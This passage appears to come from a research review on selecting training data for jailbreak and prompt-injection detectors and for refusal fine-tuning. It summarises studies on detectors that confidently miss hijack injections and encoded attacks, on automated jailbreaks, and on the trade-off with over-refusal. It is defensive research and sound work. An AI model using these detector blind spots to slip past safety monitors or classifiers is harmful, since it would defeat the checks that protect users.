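| DistilBERT, uncased | 65.4 | 66.3 | 65.8 | 70.0 |

Clustering beat random choice for four of the five classifiers, while plain uncertainty sampling did so for three. It did not help the BERT classifier whose uncertainty had guided the selection. Clustering had an advantage for RoBERTa only once the training set included the generated variants. With the human labels alone, RoBERTa scored between 63.7 and 64.3 under all four strategies.

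The core set contained no examples of non-medical emergencies, the rarest category, while the random set contained 12, the most uncertain posts 24, and the clustered set 30. These counts include the variants, so the 30 examples come from about five posts and the 12 from about two. Such emergencies make up 3% of the test posts. At that rate, 100 random posts would include five or more emergencies about a fifth of the time, and none about 5% of the time. Hassan and colleagues built only one training set per strategy, so chance could explain much of the difference.

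This experiment used posts on everyday safety topics, not jailbreaks. Nobody wrote the posts to fool a classifier, and the test posts came from the same subreddits as the training posts. A new jailbreak family is a harder case, because its prompts may look harmless to the classifier that has to select them.

### Confident errors on new attacks

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, measured the scores detectors give to attacks they miss. The attacks were mostly prompt injections, which are instructions that try to make a model abandon its assigned task, often hidden in an email or document the model is processing. Biswas tested three released detectors: ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2. He set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in a standard benchmark, then used the same threshold on other kinds of attack.

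The detectors did well on jailbreaks, which are close to what they were built to catch, but badly on "hijack" injections. These are instructions inside a document that change the form of the model's output without asking for anything harmful, for example by making the model reply in another language.

| Detector | Jailbreaks missed | Hijack injections missed | Average score for hijack injections |
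|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 13.6% | 69.3% | 15.0% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 (86M parameters) | 1.0% | 69.3% | 0.3% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 (22M parameters) | 8.3% | 96.7% | 0.5% |

Biswas's main measure is severity, the average of 1 − p over the attacks that a detector misses. It was at least 0.99 wherever there were enough misses to calculate it. Biswas points out that this follows partly from the thresholds, which range from 0.4% to 2.8%, since a missed attack by definition scores below the threshold. But missed attacks scored well below the thresholds on average, at roughly 0.1% to 0.7%. A score of 0.7% has an entropy of 0.06 bits, less than half that of the 2% prompt in the earlier example.

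When Biswas ran the injections against two open models, about 40% of those that the detectors had missed succeeded, so a detector could not safely ignore them. The success rate was similar for the injections that ProtectAI-v2 and the larger Prompt-Guard-2 had caught.

An ordinary calibration check can miss poor calibration on attacks. For the larger Prompt-Guard-2, the calibration error on injections with harmful content was 0.06 when Biswas pooled 60 attacks with 778 harmless documents, but 0.91 on the attacks alone. To judge whether uncertainty sampling will find new attacks, a developer therefore needs to check the scores of attacks separately, but a truly new family has no labelled attacks to check.

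Biswas concludes that sending uncertain inputs to a human reviewer would not catch these attacks, because they do not look uncertain. The same reasoning applies to choosing training data by uncertainty. Choosing the prompts with the highest scores in the pool, instead of those nearest 50%, might sometimes still work. Biswas also prompted Qwen2.5-7B, a general chat model, to detect injections in each input. It missed 80.5% of the hijack injections at its fixed threshold, but it scored a random injection above a random harmless document 91% of the time, so choosing its highest-scoring prompts could have found many of them. This would not have worked with ProtectAI-v2, which scored the harmless document higher more than half the time.

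Missing a family in this way matters because training on a few examples of it can greatly improve accuracy. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, trained a detector on synthetic prompts that included no attacks that were encoded or split into pieces. Its accuracy was 66.7% on a test of those two types and 418 harmless prompts. Adding 24 examples of the missing types to the training data raised this to 96.5%. On the full test set, accuracy was 76.2% with a quarter of the original training data and 75.5% with all of it, so more data of the familiar types did not help. Akhi drew the 24 examples at random from the missing types, so the gain did not depend on picking the best examples within each type.

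Akhi also tested the detector on prompts that used unfamiliar encodings. Training on the 24 examples raised its detection of harmful ones from 23.3% to 96.0%, but lowered the share of harmless ones it classified correctly from 92.0% to 9.3%. The detector had learned to treat the encoding itself as a sign of an attack because the training data contained no harmless encoded prompts, and a rule that selects only attacks cannot add them.

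### A detector that labels its own data

If jailbreaks change slowly, a detector may be able to keep up without anyone choosing or labelling new examples. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested this in *JailbreaksOverTime* with about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts come from real chatbot conversations, and about 900 of the jailbreaks come from online forums and prompt-sharing sites. To simulate daily use, Piet and colleagues drew the other 3,000 from a website where users voted on jailbreaks, picking ten for each day and favouring those with many or rapidly increasing votes.

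They trained a detector based on Llama-3.2-3B on the first month of data, using human labels. Each week after that, the latest detector labelled the new prompts, and they retrained it on all the data so far as if those labels were correct. The table shows the percentage of jailbreaks each detector missed when its threshold was set to flag 1% or 0.1% of harmless prompts.

| Detector | Missed at 1% false positives | Missed at 0.1% false positives |
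|---|---|---|
| Fixed after the first month | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly on correct labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Retraining the detector on its own labels worked as well as retraining it on correct ones, but only when it started with enough human-labelled data. With one week of human labels instead of a month, the self-labelling detector missed 2.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, slightly more than a detector that was never retrained.

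To save computation, Piet and colleagues also tried retraining on only the most uncertain prompts. Using the most uncertain half of the data raised the miss rate at 1% false positives from 0.2% to 2.2%, and using the most uncertain tenth raised it to 3.2%. The fixed detector missed 2.0%, so weekly retraining on either subset gave no benefit.

Uncertainty sampling did poorly here, but this was not a fair test of it, because the detector labelled the uncertain prompts itself. The method normally relies on a person to label them. Without one, the selected prompts were the ones most likely to have wrong labels. Piet and colleagues also ran each of these versions only once and did not compare them with a random half or tenth of the data.

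How well self-labelling works depends on how gradually the jailbreaks change. The 3,000 simulated jailbreaks come from only 76 templates, so each new template first appears among many familiar ones and then recurs. The jailbreaks and the harmless prompts also come from different sources, so differences unrelated to jailbreaking may have helped the detector. The self-labelling detector did much worse on GCG and AutoDAN, two automated attacks that search for adversarial suffixes and were not in the dataset. It caught 14% of the GCG prompts that drew a harmful response and 10% of the AutoDAN prompts that did.

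### Clustering before selection

Clustering can bring in prompts that the classifier scores with high confidence. Suppose a developer can label 200 prompts, and the pool contains a new family of attacks that all score 2%. If 200 other prompts score closer to 50%, uncertainty sampling will choose none of the new attacks. If the developer instead sorts the pool into ten clusters and takes the 20 most uncertain prompts from each, the sample will include 20 of the new attacks, provided they form their own cluster. That is close to the 24 examples that made such a difference in Akhi's experiment.

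The order of filtering and sampling matters. Hassan and colleagues took posts from every cluster, whereas *ShieldGemma* (2024), a paper on a family of safety classifiers from Google, describes a procedure that sorts the pool into clusters, keeps the examples with scores closest to 50% across the whole pool, and only then draws from the clusters in turn. In the example above, this filter would remove the new attacks before any could be drawn from their clusters. The procedure therefore also keeps 10% of the high-confidence examples in case some of those predictions are wrong.

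Google used this procedure to cut about 134,000 examples to 15,000 for human labelling. The finished classifiers outperformed several competitors, but that comparison does not separate the effect of selection from those of the base model and the rest of the data.

Clustering helps only if the new attacks end up together. Grouping prompts by topic might put a role-play request about weapons in the same cluster as a plain request about weapons. The prompts the classifier is least sure about in that cluster could then all be plain requests.

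### Disagreement between models

Another option is to replace one classifier's confidence with disagreement among several models. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBreak*, use such a measure in building a benchmark. They send each prompt to several models, have several judges decide whether each response is harmful, and take the standard deviation of the yes-or-no verdicts. Let a harmful verdict count as 1 and any other verdict as 0, and let p be the share of harmful verdicts. The average verdict is p, and so is the average squared verdict, because 0 and 1 are their own squares. The standard deviation is therefore

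$$\sigma = \sqrt{p - p^2} = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

If a fraction p of the verdicts on a prompt are "harmful", the standard deviation of the verdicts is σ = √(p(1 − p)). It is highest, at 0.5, when the verdicts split evenly, and zero when they all agree. One harmful verdict out of ten gives 0.3. Ranking prompts by σ gives the same order as ranking them by two-class entropy, but p comes from the behavior of several models, so one overconfident model cannot bring σ down to zero by itself. A high σ may still reflect differences between the judges more than differences between the models. If one judge calls every response harmful and another calls none harmful, σ is 0.5 even when all the models behave identically.

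Disagreement also cannot reveal a weakness that all the models share. Biswas found that three detectors missed 69%, 69% and 97% of hijack injections. Even if no two detectors caught the same injection, at least 35% of the injections must have got past all three. The detectors gave the same verdict on those prompts, so σ would be zero.

There is some evidence that disagreement helps in practice. *GuardReasoner* (2025) selects examples near a guard model's decision boundary for extra training. It reports that the guard model did better when this set also included hard examples found by models trained on different parts of the data, although the additions may have helped simply by making the set larger.

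*Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety* (2026) compares hard examples with randomly chosen ones for detecting harmful images. A model saw four labelled examples in its prompt before classifying each new image. It missed 38.8% of harmful images with random examples and 27.6% with examples similar to the new image from a pool of hard cases. Similar examples from a pool of regular cases did no better than random ones, so similarity alone does not explain the gain. However, these examples were in the prompt, not the training data. In another test, where a different model had selected the hard cases, they reduced the miss rate by less than one point.

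A single model can also give different answers to the same prompt. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) had a guard model classify each training prompt four times, and the model was right all four times on 85% of them. Training it further with extra copies of the prompts it had classified correctly two or three times brought only marginal improvements.

*DT-Guard* (2026) has the model attempt each prompt three times. If one or two attempts are correct, the model learns to prefer its correct answers to its wrong ones. If none are correct, it trains on written explanations of the right answer instead. In that case the wrong attempts can agree completely, so no measure of disagreement would detect the error, and only the known label reveals it. In refusal training, the rate of harmful responses to a known jailbreak reveals the same kind of failure.

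### Testing behaviour directly

Piet and colleagues built a monitor that labels new, unlabeled prompts by their effect on a model rather than their appearance. It starts with prompts that drew a harmful response from the chat model. A language model separates each one into a template and the harmful request inside it. The monitor then inserts ten other harmful requests into the template, one at a time, and sends the resulting prompts to Mistral-7B. If the responses contain at least five categories of harm, the monitor labels the original prompt a jailbreak.

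Counting categories instead of harmful responses avoids a common mistake. Mistral sometimes answered the original request instead of the new one, especially when the prompt was long. All ten responses would then be harmful but fall into the same category, so the monitor would correctly classify the template as not working for other requests.

On the ten-month dataset, the monitor flagged 1% of harmless prompts and caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that drew a harmful response. The self-labelling detector was more accurate on this familiar data, but the monitor did much better on the unseen attacks. It caught 79% of the successful GCG prompts, compared with the detector's 14%, and 51% of the successful AutoDAN prompts, compared with 10%. Most of the remaining failures occurred because the language model could not separate the template from the request when part of the prompt was gibberish.

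The monitor still relies on a safety classifier, OpenAI's moderation system, to recognize harmful responses. This is probably safer than relying on one to recognize harmful prompts. Liu and colleagues found that guard models under jailbreak attacks were generally better calibrated on responses than on prompts, and they suggest that jailbreaks change prompts more than responses.

The monitor cannot find a jailbreak until it has worked at least once, and it misses jailbreaks that work for only one request. It also needs ten more responses for every suspicious prompt. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to flag possible new attacks for human analysts, who could then add examples to the detector's training data.

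## Training on the prompts where the model fails

A model may refuse a known jailbreak five times and answer it the sixth, so running the prompt once doesn't reliably show whether the model needs training on it. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) tried each prompt 64 times and trained on those that worked most often. They compared this with training on an equal number of randomly chosen prompts, and measured over-refusal.

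### The harmful rate

Gupta and colleagues started with 5,000 harmful jailbreaks from WildJailbreak and two chat models, Llama-3-8B and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B. A response counted toward a prompt's harmful rate if at least two of three safety classifiers (WildGuard, MD-Judge and Llama Guard 3) labeled it harmful. On the 8B model, 2,607 prompts never drew a harmful response and five always did. They dropped the first group because it gives the model nothing to correct, and the second because the training responses come from the model itself, which never answered those prompts safely. That left 2,388 prompts for the 8B model and 2,488 for the 3B. For each prompt, they picked one of the model's safe responses at random and used it in every training set that contained the prompt, so differences in results between training sets cannot come from better or worse responses to the same prompt.

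This took 320,000 responses and 960,000 verdicts per model, and the estimates of low harmful rates are still imprecise. A prompt that works once in 64 attempts on average has more than a one-in-three chance of never working in 64 attempts, so some of the 2,607 discarded prompts are probably as dangerous as some in the pool. In the easier half of the 8B pool, 39% of the prompts worked only once, and a single wrong majority verdict could explain any one of those successes.

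Dropping the prompts that always get past the model did little harm here, since there were only five. But if a new jailbreak family, such as a cipher, got past the model every time, this rule would remove the whole family from the training data. Using a stock refusal as the training response for these prompts would solve the problem. Gupta and colleagues suggest having a stronger model write a safe response, which the target model would then put in its own words.

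### Failure or uncertainty

The harmful rate can also measure uncertainty, with entropy again highest at 0.5. Prompts with rates of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same entropy, but ranking by failure puts the first near the top of the pool and the second close to the middle.

| Harmful rate | Prompts, 8B model | Prompts, 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| 80% or more | 115 | 116 |
| 60–80% | 124 | 174 |
| 40–60% | 197 | 267 |
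| 20–40% | 370 | 406 |
| 10–20% | 339 | 360 |
| 5–10% | 502 | 465 |
| Under 5% | 741 | 700 |

Most prompts in the pool rarely elicit a harmful response, so even the hardest half includes prompts with low success rates. On the 8B model, this half contains 1,194 prompts, and the lowest rate among them is 0.094, or six harmful responses out of 64. The most uncertain half, with rates closest to 0.5, would be almost the same set. It could exclude only those of the 1,194 prompts with rates above about 0.9, of which there are at most 115. The two halves therefore share at least 1,079 prompts, or 90%. The same calculation for the 3B model gives 91%. The results below would probably have been similar if Gupta and colleagues had selected by uncertainty, so they are not evidence that failure is the better criterion.

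With a smaller budget, such as a tenth of the pool (239 prompts), the two rules would choose very different prompts for the 8B model. The 239 hardest prompts all have rates of at least 60%. The 239 most uncertain would be the 197 with rates between 40% and 60%, plus the 42 with rates closest to that range, so the two sets could share at most 42 prompts. An experiment with this budget could show which rule works better, but Gupta and colleagues report results only for a budget of half the pool.

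*Adaptive and Explicit safe* (2026) uses a rule closer to uncertainty sampling. It samples four responses to each of 20,000 jailbreaks, gives each response a reward, and keeps a prompt if its best and worst rewards differ by at least a set amount. The model then learns to prefer the better response to the worse one, which requires one of each. If the reward recorded only whether a response was harmful, a prompt with harmful rate h would pass with probability

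$$1 - h^4 - (1-h)^4$$

Sampling four responses per prompt and keeping only the prompts with mixed results retains, on average, 87.5% of the prompts that succeed half the time and 34% of those that succeed either 10% or 90% of the time. This filter needs only 80,000 responses for 20,000 prompts, but it discards about two-thirds of the prompts that work nine times out of ten.

Neither rule accounts for how varied the harmful responses are. A prompt that draws the same harmful response 40 times has a higher harmful rate than one that draws 20 different ones, though the second may expose more weaknesses. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence that variety helps. It trained a model to prefer refusals over its own harmful responses. Training on harmful responses from ordinary sampling reduced the attack success rate from 75% to 36%, while training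 on those from a method that looks for varied responses reduced it to 24%.

### The hardest half against a random half

Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the hardest half of its pool and, separately, on a random half. They used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They then repeated both runs with look-alikes mixed in. These are prompts that use the framings of jailbreaks, such as role-play, but ask for something harmless. The look-alikes also came from WildJailbreak, and the training used responses in which the model had complied with them. These runs alternated jailbreaks with look-alikes, using the same look-alikes in the same positions for both halves.

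The table gives attack success rates and refusal rates in percent. WildGuardMix is another collection of harmful and harmless prompts.

| Training data | ASR, WildJailbreak | ASR, WildGuardMix | Look-alikes refused, WildJailbreak | Look-alikes refused, WildGuardMix | Plain harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **8B model** | | | | | |
| None | 11.5 | 3.2 | 22.4 | 20.2 | 4.5 |
| Hard half | 2.1 | 0.3 | 83.8 | 80.4 | 32.0 |
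| Random half | 3.1 | 0.9 | 78.6 | 74.3 | 35.7 |
| Hard half and look-alikes | 5.1 | 2.9 | 49.0 | 51.2 | 14.3 |
| Random half and look-alikes | 7.9 | 4.4 | 30.0 | 39.8 | 16.7 |
| **3B model** | | | | | |
| None | 20.1 | 6.5 | 14.3 | 21.8 | 5.1 |
| Hard half | 1.1 | 0.0 | 90.0 | 94.1 | 55.1 |
| Random half | 0.9 | 0.0 | 91.4 | 92.3 | 43.5 |
| Hard half and look-alikes | 3.4 | 1.8 | 66.2 | 72.5 | 19.0 |
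| Random half and look-alikes | 6.8 | 3.8 | 52.4 | 54.5 | 13.7 |

Without look-alikes in the training data, the choice of jailbreaks made almost no difference. Training on either the hard half or the random half brought the attack success rate close to zero, which left little room for selection to help, and made the models refuse at least 74% of the look-alikes. With look-alikes included, WildJailbreak attacks on the 8B model succeeded 5.1% of the time after training on the hard half and 7.9% after training on the random half. On the 3B model, the rates were 3.4% and 6.8%.

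However, Gupta and colleagues drew the random half from the eligible pool, after removing every prompt that never worked, rather than from the original 5,000 prompts. The experiment therefore tests whether ranking the eligible prompts by harmful rate helps, but not whether the whole procedure beats a random draw from WildJailbreak, which would have needed far fewer responses and verdicts. That draw would also have included many prompts the model already refused every time, so the full advantage of selection could be larger than these figures show.

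The models also saw the hard half from hardest to easiest but the random half in random order, so some of the gap may come from training order. Shuffling the hard half would remove this difference. Gupta and colleagues also used a single training seed and do not show how much the results would vary across seeds.

The WildJailbreak test prompts are new, but they come from the same collection as the training prompts, so they are not a held-out family. WildGuardMix is a somewhat harder test, though many of the same researchers worked on both collections. The hard half still did better than the random half on WildGuardMix, by 1.5 points on the 8B model and 2.0 on the 3B. But on the 8B model, training on the hard half with look-alikes was barely better than no training (2.9% against 3.2%), and training on the random half made the model slightly less safe (4.4%). The same training raised refusals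 of WildGuardMix look-alikes from 20% to 51% with the hard half and to 40% with the random half.

Fine-tuning can change a model's safety even when the training data contains no jailbreaks. As a control, Gupta and colleagues trained on the same number of ordinary harmless prompts. On the 3B model, this reduced the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 20.1% to between 11.8% and 15.7%, depending on the length of training. Some of the 3B model's improvement may therefore have little to do with training on jailbreaks. On the 8B model, the control raised the rate slightly.

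### Better selection or more refusal?

The hard half gave more protection but caused more over-refusal. After training on it, the 8B model refused 49.0% and 51.2% of the look-alikes in the two tests, compared with 30.0% and 39.8% after training on the random half. The gap on the 3B model was about as large. A developer could also make a model refuse more harmful prompts and more look-alikes by training on the random half with fewer look-alikes, so the lower attack success rate alone does not show that the hard prompts were a better choice.

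Which half is better depends on the limit the developer sets on over-refusal. If the 8B model may refuse up to 55% of look-alikes, both mixed training sets qualify and the hard half is better. At a limit of 40%, only the random half qualifies. At 25%, neither does, and the developer should keep the original model.

The runs without look-alikes make it possible to estimate how the two halves would compare at equal over-refusal. On the 8B model, the random half gives an attack success rate of 7.9% at 30.0% over-refusal and 3.1% at 78.6%. A straight line between these points predicts the random half's attack success rate at the hard half's level of over-refusal, 49.0%:

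$$7.9 - \frac{49.0 - 30.0}{78.6 - 30.0} \times (7.9 - 3.1) \approx 6.0$$

The hard half's rate was 5.1%, so its advantage shrinks from 2.8 points to about 0.9. The other comparisons give similar results.

| Model and test | Advantage of the hard half | Estimated advantage at equal over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, WildJailbreak | 2.8 points | 0.9 points |
| 8B, WildGuardMix | 1.5 points | 0.3 points |
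| 3B, WildJailbreak | 3.4 points | 1.3 points |
| 3B, WildGuardMix | 2.0 points | 0.2 points |

Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from moving along the trade-off between safety and over-refusal. The remaining advantage may also be overestimated. The attack success rate cannot fall below zero, so each extra point of over-refusal probably brings a smaller safety gain than the last. If so, the random half would do better than the straight line predicts. Gupta and colleagues conclude that training on the hardest prompts shifts the trade-off toward safety but is not strictly preferable.

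A direct test would be to train on each half separately with several proportions of look-alikes, repeat each run with several seeds, and compare attack success rates at the same level of over-refusal. If training on the hard half still gave the lower attack success rate, the developer would be getting some benefit from the effort of finding those prompts.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that the hard half causes more over-refusal because it pushes the model toward aggressive refusal, while the random half, with its easier prompts, teaches finer distinctions. The hardest jailbreaks may also be the ones the model has most trouble telling apart from harmless prompts. This would matter because, according to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), training a model to refuse one prompt also makes it more likely to refuse others that it processes similarly. The paper also reports that harmless prompts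 with alarming wording stayed similar to harmful ones throughout safety training.

If so, the choice of harmless prompts may matter as much as the choice of jailbreaks. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), models were more likely to refuse a harmless query the closer its meaning was to phrases that trigger refusal, and training on harmless data that resembled those phrases reduced over-refusal. Gupta and colleagues used the same look-alikes with both halves, which makes the comparison clean but may put the hard half at a disadvantage. A model trained on the hard half might over-refuse less if the look-alikes matched the framings of the hardest jailbreaks.

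Training on harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones can still reduce safety somewhat. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1,000 harmful requests, then added 915 harmless requests with a similar structure. The share of harmless borderline prompts that the models answered rose from 68.9% to 78.1%, but their average safety score fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

### Choosing by a drop in the refusal signal

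The harmful rate measures how often a prompt succeeds but gives no reason for the failure. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, look for one particular cause in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to estimate at each position in the text how likely the model is to refuse:

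$$P(\text{refusal} \mid x_j) = \sigma(W^{\top} x_j + b)$$

Here xⱼ is the model's activation vector at position j, W and b are learned, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1.

In poorly protected models, this refusal score rose as the model reasoned about a harmful request, levelled off, and then dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. Yin and colleagues call the drop a refusal cliff. They traced it to a small number of attention heads, and disabling 3% of the heads brought the attack success rate below 10%. Their selection method, Cliff-as-a-judge, scores each training example by the size of the drop:

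$$\mathrm{MS} = I - I'$$

where I is the refusal score on the plateau and I′ is the score at the end. A prompt with a plateau of 0.9 and a final score of 0.2 gets 0.7. Yin and colleagues train on the examples with the highest scores, on the theory that a model that already recognizes these requests as harmful needs only a few examples to learn to act on that.

The theory also implies that Cliff-as-a-judge will pass over a jailbreak that disguises a request so well that the model never recognizes the harm, even if the jailbreak works every time. The refusal score might be 0.1 throughout, which makes the drop zero. Ranking by harmful rate would put such a prompt near the top, as long as the model refused it at least once.

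Yin and colleagues tested the method on 40,000 training examples from WildJailbreak, using two models trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. For comparison, they also selected examples that a keyword rule or Llama Guard flagged as unsafe. The table gives attack success rates in percent. The JailbreakBench prompts are plain harmful requests, and the WildJailbreak test uses jailbreaks.

| Training data | Examples | JailbreakBench, Llama-8B | JailbreakBench, Qwen-7B | WildJailbreak, Llama-8B | WildJailbreak, Qwen-7B |
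|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.0 | 31.2 | 19.0 | 38.0 |
| Everything | 40,000 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Flagged by keywords | 21,566 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| Flagged by Llama Guard | 5,616 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| Largest cliffs | 700 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Cliff-as-a-judge achieved most of the improvement with 700 of the 40,000 examples, less than 2% of the data. The Qwen model's attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell from 38% to 6% with the 700 examples and to 1% with all 40,000. The smaller set also reduced general ability less. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the Qwen model scored 45.4% before training, 44.7% after training on the 700 examples, and 42.9% after training on all 40,000.

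Yin and colleagues do not report results for a model trained on 700 randomly chosen examples, so these results do not show that the cliff score helped. The other selected sets are at least eight times as large, so they cannot replace a random baseline. Yin and colleagues also do not report over-refusal.

Other experiments suggest that a random set of this size can do fairly well. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the same Qwen-7B reasoning model on SafeChain, a different set of 40,000 safety examples. The model's average safety score rose from 45.4% to 70.6% with the full set and to 67.1% with 1,000 random examples, which is about 86% of the full set's improvement. The experiment by Cao and colleagues, in which 500 random examples nearly matched the full set, also supports this.

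The results for WildJailbreak itself depend on the model. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026, *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*) trained two models on a random 2,400 WildJailbreak examples and on all 262,000. The percentages are averages over six safety tests and five over-refusal tests.

| Model | Training examples | Safe responses to harmful prompts | Harmless prompts answered |
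|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random 2,400 | 82.3 | 63.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | All 262,000 | 89.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Random 2,400 | 89.8 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | All 262,000 | 89.9 | 71.5 |

Qwen was as safe when trained on a random 1% of WildJailbreak as when trained on the full set, but it over-refused more. Llama did worse on both measures with the random sample. Reporting only Qwen's safety would have hidden these differences. These results don't show whether a random sample of 700 would have come close to Cliff-as-a-judge or fallen well short.

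### Keeping prompts that work only in disguise

Irpan, Turner and colleagues use a simpler filter in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Google DeepMind, 2025). They give the model each harmful request in plain form and as a jailbreak, and keep the pair if the model refuses the plain request but answers the jailbreak. They then train the model to give the jailbreak the same response it gave the plain request.

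The filter requires the model to refuse the plain request so that the training response is safe. Otherwise, the model could learn to comply consistently. The filter also requires the model to answer the jailbreak, which selects prompts where the model fails. If the model responds to each jailbreak once, a prompt with a harmful rate of 0.9 is nine times as likely to pass as one with a rate of 0.1. The filter therefore favours hard prompts, using a small fraction of the compute needed to sample 64 responses to each. It also keeps jailbreaks that always work, because the safe response comes from the plain request.

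Depending on the model, 830 to 1,330 examples passed the filter. Irpan and colleagues did not train on unfiltered examples or on a random set of the same size, so the filter's contribution is unknown. The training as a whole cut the attack success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9% on jailbroken versions of ClearHarm, a set of clearly harmful requests, and from 47.2% to 8.4% on WildGuardTest, which contains jailbreak attempts labelled by people. Both results pool jailbreaks seen in training with unseen ones, so they do not show how well the protection carried over to new attacks.

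Over-refusal also rose here. Gemini answered 98.1% of WildJailbreak's harmless look-alikes before training and 73.1% after. Irpan and colleagues left out harmless training examples to compare methods in isolation, and they expect that adding some would reduce over-refusal.

They also tested whether the training responses need to come from the current model. Responses from an older model are convenient to reuse, but they may reflect outdated rules or weaker abilities. Gemma 2 supplied the older responses for Gemma 3, and Gemini 2.0 Flash supplied them for Gemini 2.5 Flash. All figures are percentages.

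| Model | Responses | ASR, ClearHarm | ASR, WildGuardTest | XSTest prompts answered | WildJailbreak look-alikes answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Older model | 3.9 | 18.7 | 83.7 | 81.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Current model | 33.7 | 20.3 | 86.0 | 92.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Older model | 6.1 | 17.4 | 83.3 | 69.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Current model | 11.0 | 18.4 | 93.0 | 89.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Older model | 11.2 | 13.9 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
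| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Current model | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |

Neither source of responses was consistently better. For all three models, the version that resisted more attacks also answered fewer harmless prompts. The sets of harmless prompts are small (86 from XSTest and 105 from WildJailbreak), so some of these differences are uncertain. However, for all three models, the version trained on older responses scored lower on MMLU, by 0.5 to 1.6 points.

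A list of failures can also become outdated during training. Gupta and colleagues calculated every harmful rate before training began, and Irpan and colleagues also built their data with the untrained model. After a few hundred examples, the model may refuse many of the prompts that once ranked as hardest, and prompts that rarely drew harmful responses before may now be the most useful to train on. Measuring the harmful rates again during training would keep the ranking current, but with 64 responses per prompt, each new ranking of the 8B model's eligible pool would take about 153,000 responses.

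## Core sets chosen from the model's internal activations

Ranking prompts by harmful rate ignores redundancy, so it can fill the training set with near-copies of one jailbreak. In tests on 90 artificial problems, Zhou and colleagues found that optimizing the subset as a whole beat taking the items with the best individual scores.

A core set is one way to choose prompts jointly. It needs a measure of distance between prompts, and comparing their text may not show how much training on one overlaps with training on another. A role-play story and a cipher look very different, but if a model processes them in much the same way, training on both may be partly redundant. Some researchers therefore measure the distance between the activations that prompts produce in the model. This takes one pass through the model per prompt, far less computation than sampling 64 responses to each.

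### Covering the pool

The k-center problem is to choose B prompts from the candidate pool P so that no prompt in the pool is far from a chosen one:

$$\min_{S \subseteq P,\ |S| \le B} \; \max_{i \in P} \; \min_{j \in S} \; d(x_i, x_j)$$

Here xᵢ is the vector that represents prompt i, and d is the distance between two vectors. The inner minimum is the distance from prompt i to its nearest chosen prompt. The largest of these distances over all prompts is called the covering radius, and the best set S makes it as small as possible.

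No known algorithm solves every large k-center problem in a reasonable time, but farthest-point sampling quickly finds an approximate solution. It starts with any prompt and repeatedly adds the one farthest from its nearest chosen neighbour until it reaches the budget. The chosen set's covering radius is at most twice the smallest possible.

Suppose the pool has five prompts, at (0,0), (1,0), (0,1), (6,0) and (0,5), and the budget is three prompts. The table shows each point's distance to its nearest chosen point when the method starts at (0,0).

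| Point | Start: (0,0) chosen | After adding (6,0) | After adding (0,5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (6,0) | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,5) | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The method adds (6,0) because it is farthest away, then (0,5), and ends with a covering radius of 1. It would choose both distant points whatever the starting point. A random choice of three points includes both only 3 times in 10, and otherwise leaves some point at least 4 units from its nearest chosen neighbour.

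Sener and Savarese refined the result of farthest-point sampling with a slower exact search, which slightly improved accuracy on their image-classification tasks. Farthest-point sampling alone still beat the other selection methods they tested. Their error bound depends on the covering radius and the size of the pool but not on the size of the core set, so in theory an extra example helps only if it reduces the radius.

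### The outlier problem

In the example, the prompt at (6,0) might use a new jailbreak technique. It might also have lost half its text in copying, or be a harmless question that someone added to the pool by mistake. Farthest-point sampling would choose it in every case, because it selects only by distance. Training on a mislabelled harmless question could increase over-refusal.

Random choice gives some protection against bad prompts. If a pool of 1,494 prompts contains ten bad ones, a random 100 will include fewer than one on average. Farthest-point sampling could include all ten if they are far from the other prompts and from one another. *Exact ratio preservation via outliers for fair $k$-center clustering* (2026) notes that the method is quite likely to choose points that later turn out to be outliers. *Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs* (2025)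 describes the same weakness in k-center selection of training data for language models.

*Mind Your Outliers!* (2021) studied active learning for models that answer questions about images. Hard-to-learn examples made up 25% to 30% of the data. Core-set selection kept choosing them because they differed from the examples it already had, and they continued to look different because the model failed to learn from them. When the researchers removed half of the pool, mostly these examples, active learning became two to three times as sample-efficient.

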